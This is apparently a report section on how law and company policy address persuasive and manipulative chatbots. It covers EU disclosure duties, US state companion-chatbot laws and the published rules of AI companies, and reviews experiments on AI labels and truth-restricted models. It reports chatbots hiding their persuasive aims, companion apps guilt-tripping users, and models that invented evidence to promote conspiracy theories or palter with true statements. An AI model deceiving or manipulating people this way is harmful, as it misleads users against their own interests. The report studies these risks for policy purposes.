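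The European Commission (2026) interprets this duty strictly in its guidelines. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is a vague reference to an "assistant". Providers can leave out the notice only if there is almost no doubt that people know they are talking to an AI, as with a coding tool available only to professional developers. One prominent notice before the first exchange will usually do. Reminders are likely to be necessary where users may become attached, as with AI companions, or are at greater risk of being misled, as with financial advice.

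These rules generally do not require a chatbot to reveal its aim. The river charity could comply by telling Maya that she was talking to an AI, without explaining why it was asking its questions. Kalla's stealth chatbot could also have complied, since its users knew they were using a chatbot.

AI agents that carry out tasks, such as making purchases or negotiating contracts, must also disclose whom they are acting for. This comes closer to revealing the agent's aim, and a shopper who learns that an agent works for the seller has a reason to check its advice.

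The disclosure duty does not cover systems that researchers develop and use solely for science, so it might not stop an experiment like the one on r/changemyview, although research ethics and data protection rules would still apply. A notice also does not make manipulation lawful, so a companion app could display "AI" beside every message and still breach Article 5.

### American state laws and consumer protection

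Comprehensive federal AI legislation has stalled in the United States, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, and states have been passing their own laws. California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first comprehensive state effort to regulate companion chatbots for minors, according to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026).

The California Legislature's *SB 243* requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise mistake it for a human, and to publish a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, companies must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

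The law does not specifically ban chatbots from making users feel guilty when they say goodbye. An earlier draft would have made companies take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use or rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) points out that the enacted law lacks the limits on manipulative engagement that Washington and Oregon have since adopted. Late amendments also replaced outside audits with self-reporting. The bill lost some support because of this and other changes that narrowed it, according to a California Legislature analysis.

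Washington and Oregon enacted their laws in March 2026. Washington's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that start or prolong a chatbot's emotional relationship with a minor. IAPP's *A view from DC* gives examples such as imitating a romantic partner and asking for purchases as if the relationship depended on them.

An app that sent "Please don't leave, I need you!" to a user it knew was 15 would probably break this Washington State rule. The rule does not protect adults. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* explains that they will get a notice at the start and a reminder every three hours. The law also excludes systems used only for customer service, according to the National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026), so it would not apply to an ordinary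 bank or water company's chatbot.

Adults must otherwise rely mainly on older laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the national version, under which leaving out an important fact can count as deception. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement after the FTC accused it of enrolling people in Prime without proper consent and making the subscription hard to cancel. A chatbot that wore down customers trying to cancel would raise similar questions, though the Amazon case did not involve one. That month, the FTC also ordered seven companies to explain how they assess the risks companion chatbots pose to children.

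The lawsuit over the 14-year-old Character.AI user combined product-safety claims with a claim of deceptive and unfair trade practices. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court did not rule on whether the app's design was unlawful. That same month, Kentucky sued Character.AI under the state's consumer-protection law.

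### What the AI companies allow

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how the companies want their models to behave. Both companies revise these documents, so the date of each version matters.

OpenAI's December 2025 Model Spec prohibits models from steering users towards an agenda of their own, whether by psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. An operator can give the model a role and a goal, within limits. OpenAI also prohibits manipulation that undermines people's autonomy, and political persuasion tailored to exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups.

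Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, allows Claude to influence people through evidence, sound arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. It treats an influence as suspect if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing it or would expect the person to be upset to find out. Operators can give Claude a persona, restrict its topics and keep their instructions confidential, but they can't have it deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, or have it use false urgency to manipulate users against their own interests.

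The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model would reach it if someone could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale. Reaching the threshold would call for stronger safeguards. The framework does not cover individual conversations or what operators may instruct a model to do, which Google leaves to separate usage policies.

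The three documents seem to allow a charity's chatbot that opens with "I'm an AI working for a river charity, and I'd like to persuade you to donate," gives true reasons and accepts a refusal. The petition chatbots are harder to place because they were instructed to conceal that they were persuading people. They would probably fail Anthropic's test, since some signers would be upset to find out. OpenAI's rule against a model having its own agenda applies less clearly, because the agenda belonged to the operator. However, a chatbot that tailored its case for voting reform to each person might come close to the political persuasion that OpenAI forbids. A single petition would be far below DeepMind's threshold.

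Written rules don't guarantee that a model will follow them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. In one, people named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with one of four leading models. The table shows the results when the researchers instructed the models to argue that the theory was true and allowed them to invent evidence.

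| Model | Tried to promote the theory | False claims | Average change in belief (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 after publishing its constitution, yet the model nearly always did as the researchers asked. Newer models may behave differently, but the results suggest that a regulator or customer should test a model's behaviour instead of relying on the company's description of it.

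### Whether labels and warnings help

Lawmakers have relied heavily on rules that require telling people they are talking to an AI. In most of the experiments with petitions, advisers and companions, the chatbots influenced participants who already knew this.

Labelling a chatbot as an AI can even make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant. A language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the person's starting view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Many people in pilot studies thought of an AI's position as fixed, so participants may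 have seen little point in trying to change it.

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite. People who believed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory debated it with a chatbot that argued against it. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot was labelled as AI, and by about 13 when it was presented as a human, such as a journalist. Participants considered the chatbot less neutral and more of a threat to their freedom when it carried the AI label, but they did not argue with it significantly more or less.

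The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their supposedly human partner was real. Those who remained may have been more trusting, which could exaggerate the advantage of the human label. The two groups were similar in age, education and initial belief, but they may still have differed in trust. Ballot and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Boissin and colleagues, which used a similar method with general conspiracy theories and found no meaningful difference between the labels.

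The difference in topics could explain why the studies conflict. People may not bother to argue with software about when to exercise but be wary of it on a subject that affects their health. Attitudes to AI may also have changed between the studies. Either way, a label doesn't reliably protect people. In the COVID-19 study, it also made a helpful conversation less effective, because people can't tell from a label whether the chatbot's argument is sound.

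Telling people the chatbot's goal is more informative and, as noted earlier, has made chatbots less persuasive. There is much less evidence on warnings during a conversation. The timing in the new state laws is poor for short conversations. The petition chats took about seven minutes, and Jessie's manipulative goodbyes came after 15 minutes, so a reminder at three hours would have missed both. A warning would be more useful just before a decision, for example when a shopping assistant recommends a sponsored book. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning shoppers to see the warning at the start, just before they choose, or not at all.

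Correcting specific false claims after a conversation can work very well. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points. The researchers then told participants that the AI had misled them, and an AI rebutted each false claim in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. But the correction came immediately, and the researchers had the full transcript. An ordinary user may never learn that they were misled.

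### Restricting a model to true claims

A developer or operator can also restrict what a model says. In another experiment, Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table compares this with an earlier experiment in which the same model was free to lie.

| GPT-4o's instructions | Rise in belief when it promoted the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against the theory |
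|---|---|---|
| Free to lie | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Accurate claims only | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |

The instruction cut the model's power to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds but did not significantly reduce its power to argue against them. This is a better result than a label would give, because the instruction mostly affected the misleading conversations. The researchers recruited the groups separately, so the comparison is slightly weaker than one within a single randomised trial, but the difference is large.

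The restriction worked partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. In many of these, it began by setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points on average. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the effect of the unrestricted model.

The remaining effect came largely from paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. For example, a chatbot can emphasise a suspicious coincidence and leave out its innocent explanation. Another AI model rated the accuracy of the claims, and even in the quarter of conversations rated most accurate, the restricted model raised belief by about 5 points.

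Conspiracy theories are also an unusually favourable test for this safeguard. An automated check classified as false 91% of the theories that participants chose, so a model restricted to the truth had little material to use. A persuader with plenty of true material would lose much less persuasive power. The river charity needs no false claims, because Maya really did take a 15-minute shower. It persuades mainly by asking about her longest shower, and a fact-checker would find nothing false in that question.

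Appeals to guilt can also be accurate and still exploit someone. A companion app could correctly tell a lonely user that they promised to talk every evening and missed the last two, and still be exploiting their fear of letting somebody down.

A stricter instruction could require the chatbot to include facts that matter to the person's decision, even if they weaken its case. With Maya, the chatbot would have to ask about the whole week of showers. Developers could then test both whether each sentence was true and what people believe at the end of the conversation.
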